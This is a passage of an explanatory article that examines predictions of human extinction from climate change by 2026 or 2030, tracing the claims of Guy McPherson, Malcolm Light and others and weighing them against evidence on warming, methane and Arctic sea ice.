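# Human extinction from climate change by 2030: the argument and the evidence

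## The claim and the climate terms needed to judge it

Near-term human extinction is the claim that climate change will leave no humans alive within years or a few decades. The date is 2026 or 2030 in its best-known versions. Proponents argue that vanishing polar ice, thawing permafrost and escaping methane will trigger warming too fast for people or most other complex life to adapt.

The claim's most prominent advocate is Guy McPherson, an American ecologist who has since conceded that his earlier predictions were wrong. Climate scientists accept much of his evidence, including that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, Arctic sea ice is shrinking, permafrost holds a great deal of carbon, and some warming causes more warming. They dispute the amounts and speeds, so a term like "feedback" is of little use in judging the claim without figures for how many degrees it would add and over how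 many years. More cautious warnings of extinction cover a much longer period. Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* sees a real extinction risk from climate breakdown in the centuries after 2100.

### Extinction, collapse and mass extinction

Writers on the subject often treat three different outcomes as interchangeable. In *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near*, for example, McPherson (2026) is pleasantly surprised that humans are still here "even though Earth is amid a Mass Extinction Event", as if a mass extinction should also bring human extinction.

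Human extinction means the death of every person, so even a few thousand survivors on one continent would make the prediction false. *Yes, the Climate Crisis May Wipe out Six Billion People* (Rees, 2019), by the ecologist who created the "ecological footprint", gives an often-repeated death toll for a world 4°C hotter. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so six billion deaths would have left 1.7 billion, roughly the world population of 1900. That would be by far the worst catastrophe in history, but still a long way from extinction.

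Civilisational collapse is a large, lasting and worldwide loss of population and social organisation that some people survive. In *10 Reasons Our Civilization Will Soon Collapse*, Urban (2022) expects it within the lifetimes of most people now alive. He borrows a definition that says collapse has happened once lawful services can no longer supply most people with basics such as water, food and energy at a reasonable cost. He forecasts that by the late 21st century people will live much as they did in the early 19th. But he thinks extinction is unlikely, because small groups of humans survived very difficult conditions for tens of thousands of years.

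His reason points to a difference in mechanism between societal collapse and extinction. Modern societies depend on one another for grain, fuel, credit and spare parts, so a failure in a few places can spread to the rest. A run of bad harvests in the main exporting countries could bring down a government on another continent, but it would not kill the people of a fishing village in southern Chile who eat what they catch. Extinction needs a cause that reaches that village and every place like it, and persists until nobody is left.

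A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of all species, by convention about three quarters, in a geologically short time. *Contextualising anthropogenic extinctions* (Hatfield, 2025) describes the concern that human activity may be causing a sixth mass extinction. "Geologically short" can mean many thousands of years, so a mass extinction could be under way through all of recorded history without threatening most people in any given decade. It also doesn't determine whether a particular species survives. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three quarters of species, including every dinosaur except the birds, but the small mammals from which humans descend survived. Humans are also better placed than most species to survive, since they live in nearly every climate on land and can store food, dig wells and move.

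### Forcing, feedback, sensitivity and tipping points

The Earth absorbs sunlight and sheds heat to space as infrared radiation. Radiative forcing is a change that gases, particles or surface changes impose on this balance, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide the forcing grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds about the same amount, close to 3.9 watts per square metre:

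$$\Delta F \approx 3.9 \times \log_2 (C / C_0)$$

Here *C* is the present concentration and *C*₀ the earlier one. *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), a release from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that carbon dioxide averaged 426.8 parts per million in 2025, or 153% of its 1750 level. For that increase, the formula gives a forcing of about 2.4 watts per square metre. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further tonne of carbon dioxide adds slightly less forcing than the one before, which counts against claims of explosive warming.

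When a forcing warms the surface, the surface radiates more heat, and warming continues until the planet gives off as much energy as it takes in. The planet still takes in more than it gives off, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this energy imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995. Some warming would therefore still follow even if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed where they are.

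A feedback is an effect of warming that adds to the warming or reduces it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which amplifies the warming. The loss of snow and ice also amplifies it, because darker ground and open water absorb more sunlight. A warmer planet also radiates more heat to space, which is a damping feedback and the strongest of all.

An amplifying feedback does not necessarily cause runaway warming. If every degree of warming causes another half degree, an initial degree leads to 0.5 more, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two degrees. More generally, if each degree causes a further *f* degrees, the total is 1/(1 − *f*) times the initial warming, which is finite as long as *f* stays below one. Because the total depends on how strong the feedbacks are, their number carries little information. McPherson (2026), in *Means of Extinction*, attributes the predicted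 extinction to 68 self-reinforcing feedback loops, but 68 tiny ones (some of them the same process under two names) can matter less than one large one.

Wetlands give off more methane as they warm, and this feedback is already happening. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands emitted 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in 2010–2019 than in the decade before, mostly because of rising temperatures. That increase equals about 2% of the methane that human activity emitted in 2024.

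Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, usually put at around 3°C. It includes the fast feedbacks from water vapour, clouds, snow and sea ice, but not feedbacks that change the amount of carbon in the air, such as thawing permafrost or an ocean that takes up less carbon dioxide. *El Niño Could be a Preview of the Near Future* (Sinclair, 2026) quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather on these two sources of uncertainty. Under current policies, Hausfather expects about 2.9°C of warming by 2100, and perhaps 4°C if the climate system responds badly. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, so even if climate sensitivity were very high, not all of the resulting warming would occur by 2030.

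A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, often irreversibly. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, and melts faster. Past some point the loss continues even if the world stops warming, but a whole ice sheet takes centuries to millennia to disappear. A 2026 paper in the journal *One Earth*, whose abstract McPherson quotes, warns that crossing such thresholds "could commit the planet to a hothouse trajectory". That commitment may happen within decades, while the changes that follow may take thousands of years.

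### Carbon dioxide and methane

Methane matters to the extinction argument because, tonne for tonne, it traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. It lasts about 12 years on average before reactions in the air turn it into carbon dioxide and water. Of a tonne released today, about 37% will be left after 12 years, 14% after 24 and under 2% after 50. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime. Plants and the ocean take up roughly half of a release within decades, but much of the rest stays in the air for many centuries.

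Methane's warming effect relative to carbon dioxide depends on the period measured. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane traps about 80 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over 100 years, it traps about 28 times as much, which is roughly the factor Forster and colleagues use to convert methane emissions to carbon dioxide equivalent. By the 100-year measure, methane made up 9.3 of the 56.8 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent that human activity emitted in 2024, or about a sixth.

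Because methane is short-lived, the extra amount in the air from a steady source levels off once the air destroys as much as the source supplies, whereas carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. The extra methane levels off at about 12 times the yearly release. A new leak of 10 million tonnes a year would therefore add at most about 120 million tonnes to the some 5,300 million tonnes in the atmosphere today. Methane from very large releases would last somewhat longer, because they use up the chemicals that destroy the gas. Even so, methane could cause abrupt warming only if an enormous quantity escaped within a decade or so.

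### How warm the world is now

Scientists combine readings from weather stations, ships, buoys and satellites, and express the result as a difference from the average for 1850–1900, which stands in for the climate before heavy industry. They compare each month with the same month in that period, so a cooler month can be further above its baseline than a warmer one. The world averaged 15.35°C in October 2026, according to 潘 (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, and 14.53°C in November, according to 张 and 朱 (2026), in *全球单月平均气温或首次较工业化前高出2摄氏度*. November is cooler than October every year, but in 2026 it was 2.05°C above its baseline, compared with 1.75°C for October.

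These figures come from ERA5, a European dataset that goes back to 1940 and uses a weather model to fill the gaps between observations. Hausfather (2026) points out in *The first month above 2C* that November 2026 was the first of the dataset's 1,043 months to reach 2°C, and that it beat the previous record, from December 2023, by more than a quarter of a degree. It only narrowly exceeded 2°C, however, and datasets have differed by as much as 0.1°C in recent years, so other groups, whose figures take longer to appear, may well put the month below 2°C. For the whole of 2023, Breakthrough's *The heat is on* lists 1.54°C from the research group Berkeley Earth and 1.48°C from Copernicus, the EU climate service that produces ERA5.

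The obvious cause is El Niño, a natural and temporary warming of the equatorial Pacific that releases stored ocean heat into the air. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) includes a forecast that the current one will reach record strength by December. Samantha Burgess of Copernicus said in NPR's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026) that a typical El Niño adds about 0.2°C to the global average temperature and this one may add twice that. The effect on a single month can be larger. Hausfather calculates that the peak month in earlier big El Niños was 0.35 to 0.45°C above the long-term trend, and November 2026 was nearly 0.6°C above it. He would not be surprised by another month or two above 2°C, and he expects 2027 to be the warmest year on record.

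Then the extra heat should fade, as it did last time. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* has the global average dropping from 1.5°C in 2024 to 1.39°C in 2025. Swings like these are the reason why the Paris Agreement's limits refer to long-term warming, a 20-year average. The shorter the period, the higher the number one can find:

| Period | Warming above 1850–1900 | Source |
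|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2026 | 2.3°C | Hausfather |
| November 2026 | 2.05°C | Hausfather |
| January to September 2026 | about 1.47°C | WMO |
| 2025 | 1.39°C | Climate Change Tracker |
| 2016–2025 | 1.26°C | Forster and colleagues |
| 20-year average, at present | 1.4 to 1.5°C | Hausfather |

The last row is higher than the one above it because the ten-year average is centered on about 2021, while a 20-year average for today is centered on 2026. The 20-year average runs into the mid-2030s, so it is partly an estimate.

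McPherson writes that the world has been beyond 2°C since October 2023, but no day in ERA5 had reached 2°C by then. The first two days to do so were 17 and 18 November 2023, the dates given in Truthdig's *The Two-Degree Future Is Now*. The first month at 2°C came three years later, and Hausfather expects the 20-year average to reach that level between 2043 and 2047 on current trends. Using an earlier baseline would not make McPherson's statement correct, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates only about 0.1°C of human-caused warming between 1750 and 1850–1900. McPherson also says *The Guardian* was incorrect to refer to 1.3°C of heating "in recent years", but that figure is a fair rounding of the ten-year average.

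The warming trend is still not reassuring. Hausfather puts it at 0.34°C per decade, about twice the rate of 1970 to 2000. His estimate comes from a curve fitted to the temperature record, and such curves are least certain at the end. His figure for the past 30 years is 0.28°C per decade. Forster and colleagues estimate 0.27°C per decade for human-caused warming alone, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. William Ripple and colleagues estimate 0.36°C per decade since 2010, in the study reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (2026). The November heat also came early. NPR reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler checked 45 climate models for their first month above 2°C and found a midpoint of 2034. Johan Rockström, who directs a climate institute in Potsdam, sees the "first signs of instability" in the November heat. A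 record El Niño is part of the reason it came early, but how large a part will only become clear from temperatures in the years after 2027.

At 0.34°C per decade, long-term warming would increase by about 0.14°C between now and the end of 2030. To reach even the 4°C in Rees's essay by then, the world would have to warm about eighteen times as fast as it does today.

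## Who predicted extinction by 2026 or 2030, and how the argument runs

The people who predicted human extinction by 2026 or 2030 expected warming to accelerate sharply, and nearly all of them expected the acceleration to begin in the Arctic. There were only a few of them: Malcolm Light, a retired earth scientist; a campaign called the Arctic Methane Emergency Group; a blogger who writes as Sam Carana; and Guy McPherson. They relied heavily on one another. Carana's blog, Arctic News, published Light's articles and the campaign's declaration. Light took much of his data from Carana, and McPherson drew on both, so an error in one forecast could easily pass into the others.

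### The Arctic methane warnings

In *Global Extinction within one Human Lifetime*, Light (2012) calculated that methane from the Arctic seabed would end all life on Earth before the middle of the century. His average extinction dates were 2031.8 for the northern hemisphere and 2047.6 for the southern. He expected property in Antarctica's mountains to be valuable to people who wanted to survive a few decades longer.

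The calculation starts with a methane reading on Svalbard, north of Norway, which jumped to 2,040 parts per billion in August 2010. Light paired it with a patch of unusually warm air over the Arctic Ocean. He assumed that this air had gone from 4°C above normal in 2010 to 20°C above normal in 2011, and that methane had caused the whole difference. To get that much warming, he made methane about 1,000 times as strong as carbon dioxide, more than ten times the usual 20-year figure. He then combined the resulting Arctic curve with a global one and calculated when the planet would reach 26.66°C, the temperature he gave for the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago.

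Winds can make part of the Arctic 20°C warmer than normal for days or weeks, so Light's comparison can't show how much warming methane causes. The Svalbard reading was about 13% above the world average then. Even if the whole atmosphere had held that much methane, the extra forcing would have been about 0.1 watts per square metre, enough to cause less than 0.1°C of eventual warming. The 26.66°C threshold is also odd, because many species survived the Permian extinction.

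Some of his other dates have already passed. In August of the same year, Light (2012) expected the Arctic Ocean to lose its sea ice by 2015 and the oceans to begin rising by 15 centimetres a year soon afterwards. He predicted that the sea would breach London's flood barrier by 2029 and reach the base of the Washington Monument by 2031. The Arctic still had summer sea ice in 2015, and sea level is rising by about half a centimetre a year.

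The Arctic Methane Emergency Group's *Declaration of Emergency* (2012) also called a collapse of the sea ice "more than likely by 2015", but it gave no date for extinction. It warned that if one or two percent of the methane in the Arctic continental shelf escaped, the rest might follow in an unstoppable chain reaction. Crops would fail, then civilisation would collapse, and no amount of adaptation could make the runaway warming "survivable". The group still thought there was time to prevent this, and it wanted governments to cool the Arctic within months, by geoengineering if necessary. Its *AMEG Strategic Plan* (2012), which followed in December, concentrated on the danger of global famine.

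The group took its case to a committee of the British parliament, where climate scientists disputed it. Hunt (2012), in *As the Arctic sea ice melts, be wary of ‘Methane Emergency’ claims*, quotes Julia Slingo of the UK's Met Office, who doubted that heat at the ocean's surface could reach the seabed as fast as the group supposed. Tim Lenton, a specialist in tipping points, thought that methane from frozen stores might double the warming from 3 to 6°C, but only over thousands or tens of thousands of years.

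*Will humans be extinct by 2026?*, a 2016 Arctic News post that Carana has updated several times, describes a chain of events that begins with the retreat of sea ice. The open water absorbs more sunlight, and storms stir the warm water down to the floor of the shallow Arctic seas, where it melts the ice that holds the sediment together. A small disturbance such as an earthquake then lets methane erupt. The extra heat sets off firestorms in the forests and peatlands of Russia and North America, and soot from the fires speeds up the melting of the glaciers that feed rivers. Within a few years, shortages of food, water and shelter threaten most or all life. Carana mostly writes that these things "could" happen, but adds up the possible warming to 18.44°C by 2026.

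### McPherson's changing dates

McPherson taught ecology and natural resources at the University of Arizona for twenty years. In *We're Done* (2012), he recalls concluding in 2002, well before he settled on 2026, that climate change would probably drive humans extinct by 2030. He told the economist Rajani Kanth in an interview, *On Imminent Human Extinction* (2018), that he reached this view while he and a co-editor were preparing a book on the subject, and that he found the evidence overwhelming. He then found some hope in peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to decline. He thought that if oil ran short soon enough, the industrial economy would collapse and stop heating the planet. In a 2007 essay, he expected the world's cities to begin losing electricity for good in 2012.

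By June 2012 he had given up that hope. He returned to 2030, and gave people in the interior of large continents until 2020 at the latest. His evidence included Light's forecast of the end of all life. He also cited the International Energy Agency as predicting a planet 6°C warmer by 2035. The agency's energy projections did run to 2035, but 6°C was the warming those emissions would eventually cause. He also claimed that the Earth had warmed by more than 1°C in three days when the United States grounded its aircraft in September 2001. Researchers had actually found a wider gap between day and night temperatures, and only over the United States.

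He gave longer estimates over the next two years. In *The Coming 'Instant Planetary Emergency'* (The Nation, late 2013), he expected 3.5 to 5°C of warming by mid-century, "possibly much sooner", and could see no human habitat at 3.5 to 4°C. Pacific Media Watch's *NZ* (2014) reported him saying that humans faced extinction within 40 years unless they immediately stopped industrial civilisation. He now believes that stopping it would kill everyone sooner.

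The best-known version of the prediction comes from McPherson's interview with Paul Henry on New Zealand television, broadcast on 24 November 2016, which McPherson reprinted as *Born in Captivity* (2016). He told Henry, "I can't imagine there will be a human on the planet in ten years." When Henry repeated the figure in disbelief, McPherson said that we didn't even have ten years. The climate scientist James Renwick heard him speak a few weeks later. In *Guy McPherson and the end of humanity (not)*, Renwick traced the scientific part of the talk largely to an Arctic News post that added up possible feedbacks to about 10°C of warming within a decade. According to Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018), McPherson still predicted extinction by 2026 in March 2018 and suggested that it might come even sooner.

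In the interview with Kanth that October, he predicted "no humans on Earth by 2026". He also said that humans would lose their habitat before 2025, a stage he calls functional extinction, and that a few people would survive it by "a few years". The two statements aren't quite consistent, since a few years could easily extend past 2026. Functional extinction is also hard to test. In a comment under one of his 2019 essays, he suggested that all mammals were already functionally extinct, which would mean that his prediction had come true while nearly eight billion people were alive.

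McPherson's published dates have moved both later and earlier, although he told Kanth that he had often changed his mind and had always shortened the time left. He went from 2030 to about a hundred years away, gradually back to 2030, out to as much as 40 years away in 2014, and then to 2026. He was still associated with 2026 in January 2023, when BizNews put "Humans will be extinct by 2026" in the title of an interview with him, according to the source list of the podcast episode *How to Lose Friends and Demoralize People*.

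McPherson returned to the 2030 date in a newsletter post written between late 2023 and late 2025. He noted that the Arctic had kept its ice, "contrary to the predictions of renowned scholars". If the ice remained, he wrote, the odds of humans lasting beyond 2030 were "essentially zero". Among other research, he cited a paper on the possible return of a Pliocene-like climate as early as 2030 and another on how extinctions can spread from species to species. None of the studies he cites in the post gives a date for human extinction, so the year is his own inference.

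McPherson had already admitted in that post that he had "incorrectly predicted our extinction in the past". He repeated the admission on 24 November 2026, ten years to the day after the Henry interview went out. This time he attributed the mistake to "other scholars" whose work he had used. That is partly fair, because Light and Carana did publish dates for extinction. But climate scientists were telling him in 2016 that his sources were wrong, and he chose to believe Carana over them. He offers no new date, and he still maintains that the Earth is much closer to a hothouse state than published research indicates.

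Even readers who expect a catastrophe have found his dates hard to accept. Theta (2015), in *Near Term Human Extinction*, raised the 2030 prediction on a forum about Arctic sea ice and remarked that McPherson "seems to move this date around a little". One person who replied expected civilisation to collapse and billions to die, but thought that small, scattered groups would survive for the foreseeable future.

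### Seven paths to extinction

McPherson (2019) summarizes his reasons in *Seven Distinct Paths to Loss of Habitat for Humans*. He says that any one of the seven paths would soon lead to extinction.

Two of the paths involve methane. McPherson says that up to 50 gigatonnes could escape from beneath the Arctic Ocean at any time, citing a 2008 conference presentation by Natalia Shakhova and colleagues. He claims that half that amount would deprive humans of habitat within months. He also says that permafrost on land is already releasing methane at exceptionally high rates.

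The next two points form what a friend of McPherson's named the "McPherson Paradox". Greenhouse gases heat the planet if industry carries on, but if it stops, the planet loses the cooling effect of airborne pollution and heats up even faster. McPherson therefore regards action on climate change as futile. He says a 35% cut in industrial activity would warm the world by 1°C within a few weeks. A reader pointed out below the essay that the article he had linked to gave that warming for 2100. "It's always 2100," McPherson replied, and called the date a trick to convince people they had plenty of time.

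McPherson also expects a failed grain harvest to bring down civilisation, citing a finding that fields treated with farm chemicals had 83.3% fewer earthworms than other land. He next points to an ice-free Arctic Ocean, which he says one study projected for 2016, give or take three years. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, such forecasts came from curves that a few researchers had fitted to past ice records. As evidence of what would follow, McPherson quotes Finland's president, who said, "If we lose the Arctic, we lose the globe."

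The last path was the El Niño of 2019. McPherson thought the heat it released would likely worsen heatwaves and crop failures enough to cause functional extinction. That El Niño was weak and was over by the end of that summer. A much stronger one began in 2023 and ended in 2024.

Failed harvests could kill an enormous number of people, but others would survive, and the essay doesn't explain what would happen to them. McPherson offers an explanation elsewhere. He told Kanth that once society collapses, more than 450 nuclear plants will melt down and the radiation will kill all life, though he added "perhaps not at all". In the later post he says that the radiation will also destroy the ozone layer and superheat the planet.

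Reactor fuel needs cooling for years after a shutdown, so a sudden worldwide collapse could cause serious accidents, but that doesn't mean they would cause extinction. The Chernobyl reactor burned in the open for days in 1986, and today wolves and elk live around it, along with a few elderly people who moved back. A meltdown also wouldn't damage ozone the way a nuclear explosion can, because it produces no fireball to carry nitrogen oxides up to the ozone layer. If reactor accidents did kill the last survivors, climate change would have caused the extinction only indirectly.

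### The argument in five premises

The writers disagree about details, and none of them sets out the argument in numbered steps. Its climate part comes to this:

1. Arctic summer sea ice vanishes within years, and the loss heats the planet abruptly.
2. Permafrost thaws in the heat and quickly releases its carbon as carbon dioxide and methane.
3. Methane beneath the Arctic seabed escapes in a burst.
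4. These feedbacks and others, such as extra water vapour and the loss of aerosol masking, add up to many degrees of warming within years.
5. Warming of that size and speed leaves humans no habitat anywhere.

The conclusion depends on both of the last two premises. If the warming is small or slow, there is no reason to expect extinction by 2030. If it is large and fast but people can still live in Patagonia or northern Canada, it would be a catastrophe, but some people would survive.

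The first three premises matter because they supply the heat for the fourth, so the argument could still hold without any one of them if the others supplied enough. For example, McPherson points out in the 2019 essay that Shakhova's estimate didn't require an ice-free Arctic, and in the later post he predicts extinction by 2030 even if the sea ice remains for decades.

If all three fail, though, little is left that could cause many degrees of warming in a few years. Water vapour can't start the warming, because air must warm before it can hold more. Ordinary greenhouse gas emissions are already included in the present warming rate. That would leave the loss of aerosol masking, which first requires industry to shut down across much of the world.

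Speed matters in all of the first four. Permafrost could release a great deal of carbon over three centuries and do lasting damage to the climate, but that would not be evidence that humans will be extinct by 2030.

The amount of warming is a further difficulty, because assuming more of it makes the fifth premise easier to believe but the fourth harder. Warming of 18.44°C would raise the world's average temperature to about 32°C, and few people would argue that human life could then go on as normal. But no measurement suggests anything close to that by 2026. In his later post, McPherson's argument assumes much less warming. He describes the Pliocene as at least 2°C warmer than today and says that a return to it by 2030 "ensures our near-term extinction". That temperature is less far-fetched, but he then has to explain why another 2°C would kill everyone, including people who now live in cool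 places.

### Other statements about 2030

Several well-known warnings mention 2030 or a nearby year without predicting extinction. The most influential is the special report on 1.5°C of warming that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in October 2018. In scenarios that hold warming to about that level, net global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. The report also estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its then-current rate.

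*The Guardian* summed up the IPCC report in a headline as 12 years "to limit climate change catastrophe", which people shortened within months to "12 years left". The American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in January 2019 that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, and later explained that she hadn't meant it literally. The IPCC had given 2030 as a milestone for cutting emissions. Emissions have since risen, so the world will almost certainly miss it. That makes it much harder to stay near 1.5°C, and the damage grows with each further fraction of a degree, but nothing in the report suggests that humanity will go extinct in 2030.

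McPherson writes in *Living with urgency on a dying planet* (Weekly Hubris) that the IPCC gave us until 2030 to hold warming at 1.5°C, which is fairly close to what the IPCC said. But he places this in a series of official deadlines, beginning with a UN official's warning in 1989 that the world had until 2000 to avoid catastrophic climate change, and concludes that it was already too late by then. He also often says the IPCC has declared climate change "irreversible". The panel uses that word for changes such as sea-level rise, which nobody can undo for centuries or longer but which can still leave people time to move.

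The other statement began with James Anderson, a Harvard chemist who had helped explain the ozone hole. In January 2018 *Forbes* reported a talk in which he said the world had five years for an effort on the scale of the Second World War to stop carbon pollution, remove carbon dioxide from the air and reflect sunlight away from the poles. That June the climate activist Greta Thunberg tweeted that a top climate scientist was warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless we stopped using fossil fuels over the next five years. She linked to an article on another website, and the mention of extinction seems to have come from its headline.

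Greta Thunberg's 2018 tweet warned that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years, but it set no date for the extinction. She later deleted it, and in 2023 many people mocked it as a failed prediction that humanity would be gone by then. James Anderson, the scientist whose warning she shared, did make a prediction that can be checked. He said in a talk that there was essentially no chance that any permanent ice would remain in the Arctic after 2022. The Arctic Ocean still had more than four million square kilometres of ice at its yearly low point each September from 2022 to 2025.

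## Would an ice-free Arctic summer cause abrupt warming?

The first premise is that the Arctic Ocean will lose its summer ice within years and that the loss will abruptly heat the planet. The best-known predicted dates for an ice-free summer have passed, and the ocean still has millions of square kilometres of ice at its yearly low point. However, such a summer is likely within a few decades, and an ice-free day could come by chance around 2030. The extinction argument depends on how much warming the loss would add, and most estimates are a few tenths of a degree.

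### A day, a month or every summer

Researchers call the Arctic ice-free when less than one million square kilometres of sea ice remain, an area about the size of Egypt. The threshold is above zero because the thick ice along the northern coasts of Greenland and Canada should outlast the rest. *Revisiting the Last Ice Area projections* finds that, with moderate to high warming, thick ice survives among Canada's northernmost islands for 10 to 20 years after the central Arctic begins to melt out regularly.

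The ice-free threshold of one million square kilometres can apply to a day, a month or a run of years. Heuzé and Jahn (2024), in *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030*, looked for the first ice-free day in 366 simulations from 11 climate models. The first ice-free spell lasted from 1 to 71 days, with an average of 25. Most older projections refer to a September with an average below the threshold, which in the simulations sometimes came in the same year as the first ice-free day and sometimes decades later. The IPCC has also used "reliably ice-free", which means more than five consecutive years below the threshold.

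The extinction argument depends on a lasting loss of ice, but the first ice-free day could come in a single unusual summer, and the next September could have millions of square kilometres of ice again. Alexandra Jahn said in a CU Boulder release (2024) that the first such day "won't change things dramatically", although it would show how much greenhouse gases have altered the Arctic Ocean.

### Why the early forecasts failed

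Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice physicist at Cambridge, was the best-known scientist predicting that the Arctic's summer ice would soon disappear. In 2012 he told *The Guardian* that it would be gone in the summers of 2015–16. In June 2015, for a yearly collection of research groups' forecasts, he predicted that the ice would average 0.98 million square kilometres that September. The actual figure was 4.6 million, according to climate scientist Ed Hawkins's blog, Climate Lab Book (2016). Wadhams then moved the date to 2017 or 2018. In Science Feedback's *Analysis of "Next year or the year after"* (2016), several scientists said that he offered no real argument for the new forecast and that an ice-free summer was probably decades away.

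The date that McPherson cites, 2016 plus or minus three years, came from Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School. Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, quotes his team's estimate that less than 9,000 cubic kilometres of ice remained in autumn 2007 and that, at the recent rate of loss, a nearly ice-free summer was nine years away. This implies a loss of about 1,000 cubic kilometres a year. *The Guardian* credited the date to an advanced new climate model, but Maslowski told Pidcock that his team hadn't yet used the model to make such a prediction. They had extended the past trend. The annual minimum extent of Arctic sea ice stayed above four million square kilometres throughout his range, from 2013 to 2019.

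Arctic ice had thinned as well as shrunk, and a map of its area misses the thinning, so ice volume seemed a sensible measure to extrapolate. But extrapolating in a straight line means assuming that the last 1,000 cubic kilometres will melt as easily as the first. Thin ice insulates the sea poorly, so in winter the water beneath it loses heat faster and new ice thickens faster. The surviving ice is also harder to melt because of its location. Thoman (2026) explains in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* that by early September the ice farther south has mostly gone, and what remains is largely north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter.

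The steep decline in Arctic sea ice during the 2000s was also a misleading guide to future losses, because extending it forward assumed that natural variability would keep adding to the loss. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies which conclude that natural variability contributed at least as much as human influence to that decline.

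England and colleagues found no statistically significant decline in September Arctic sea ice between 2005 and 2024. The ice shrank by about 0.3 million square kilometres per decade, a fifth to a quarter of the rate between 1993 and 2012. Ice volume also hardly changed after 2010. In climate models with rising greenhouse gases, a slowdown like this has a nearly 20% chance, so it doesn't suggest that the models are badly wrong or that warming has stopped. England and colleagues think the ice would probably have grown over those 20 years without human influence.

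In 2026 the ice reached its minimum on 12 September, at 4.60 million square kilometres. That ties with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for the tenth lowest in nearly 48 years of satellite records, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). The 20 lowest minimums are those of the last 20 years, and Thoman calculates that the 2026 figure is nearly 15% below that of any year before 2007. So the ice dropped to a lower level around 2007 and has stayed there. *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover* (2012) reported that since 2007 the ocean had lost about a million square kilometres more ice each summer and autumn than before. This was an abrupt change in part of the climate system, but it was well short of a total loss of summer ice.

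The slowdown may already be ending in winter. Winter ice also seemed stable until the early 2020s. Then ice extent during the growing season, November to January, hit a record low in the winter of 2024–25 and another the following year. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) report in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* that the 20-year winter decline is statistically significant again. For September, England and colleagues put the chance that the slowdown lasts another five years at nearly one in two, and another ten years at one in four. In the models, the ice tends to shrink faster than usual for a while after such pauses end.

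### When the summer ice could disappear

The Arctic will probably have its first ice-free September around the middle of the century. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC expected this under intermediate and high emissions but not under low ones. *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2023) corrected the models with observations and projected an ice-free Arctic under low emissions too. *Revisiting the Last Ice Area projections* cites model projections in which most summers become ice-free starting sometime between 2035 and 2067.

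The chance of an ice-free summer depends heavily on future emissions. Notz and Stroeve (2018) calculated in *The Trajectory Towards a Seasonally Ice-Free Arctic Ocean* that keeping this chance below 5% in any given year would require emitting less than 500 gigatonnes more carbon dioxide. The world has since emitted roughly two thirds of that, at about 40 gigatonnes a year.

The first ice-free day should come earlier than the first ice-free month. Heuzé and Jahn measured how long each of 366 simulations took to reach an ice-free day, starting from the last year in which it had at least as much ice at its minimum as the real Arctic had in 2023. Half took 24 years or less. Nine took only three to six years, and headlines about an ice-free Arctic before 2030 come from these nine simulations.

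Nine out of 366 is about 2.5%, but that isn't the probability of a fast loss, because the share depends on how many simulations each model supplied. One model supplied 205, of which two were fast, and another supplied ten, of which three were fast. Jahn described the fast cases to Scientific American's *The Arctic Could Be Functionally Ice-Free in Just a Few Years* as "the outer edge of what could happen", but they are physically plausible. In all nine, a warm autumn, winter and spring thinned the ice, and in six of them storms broke up what was left in the final summer. The total drop is less than three times the fall that satellites recorded between the minimums of 2011 and 2012. The fast simulations also had 10 to 15 years of little or no decline beforehand, so the recent slowdown does not rule out a fast loss.

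The count restarts whenever the minimum rises back above the 2023 level. It has probably restarted, because the ice covered more ocean on its lowest day in 2026 than it did on average in September 2023. A three-year path from 2026 would lead to an ice-free day in 2029, and a six-year path to one in 2032. Some scientists outside the extinction debate have also considered such dates possible. In 2013 Mark Serreze of NSIDC told Pidcock that the summer ice might be gone as early as 2030, although he thought 2016 extremely unlikely. Promising that the ice will survive is therefore an unwise answer to the extinction argument.

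### How much heat the loss of ice adds

Snow-covered ice reflects most sunlight, while dark water absorbs about six times as much as the ice does. The water warms and melts more ice, which exposes more water. This is called the ice-albedo feedback, albedo being the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. The feedback's strength depends on how much sunlight there is to absorb, and there isn't much in September, when the ice reaches its minimum extent.

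At 80°N the sun stays up all day in June. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 515 watts per square metre over 24 hours at the June solstice, more than the equator gets. The average falls to about 75 by the September equinox, when the sun stays near the horizon, and to zero in midwinter. Open water therefore absorbs little extra energy in September and none in December, when it loses heat to the cold air.

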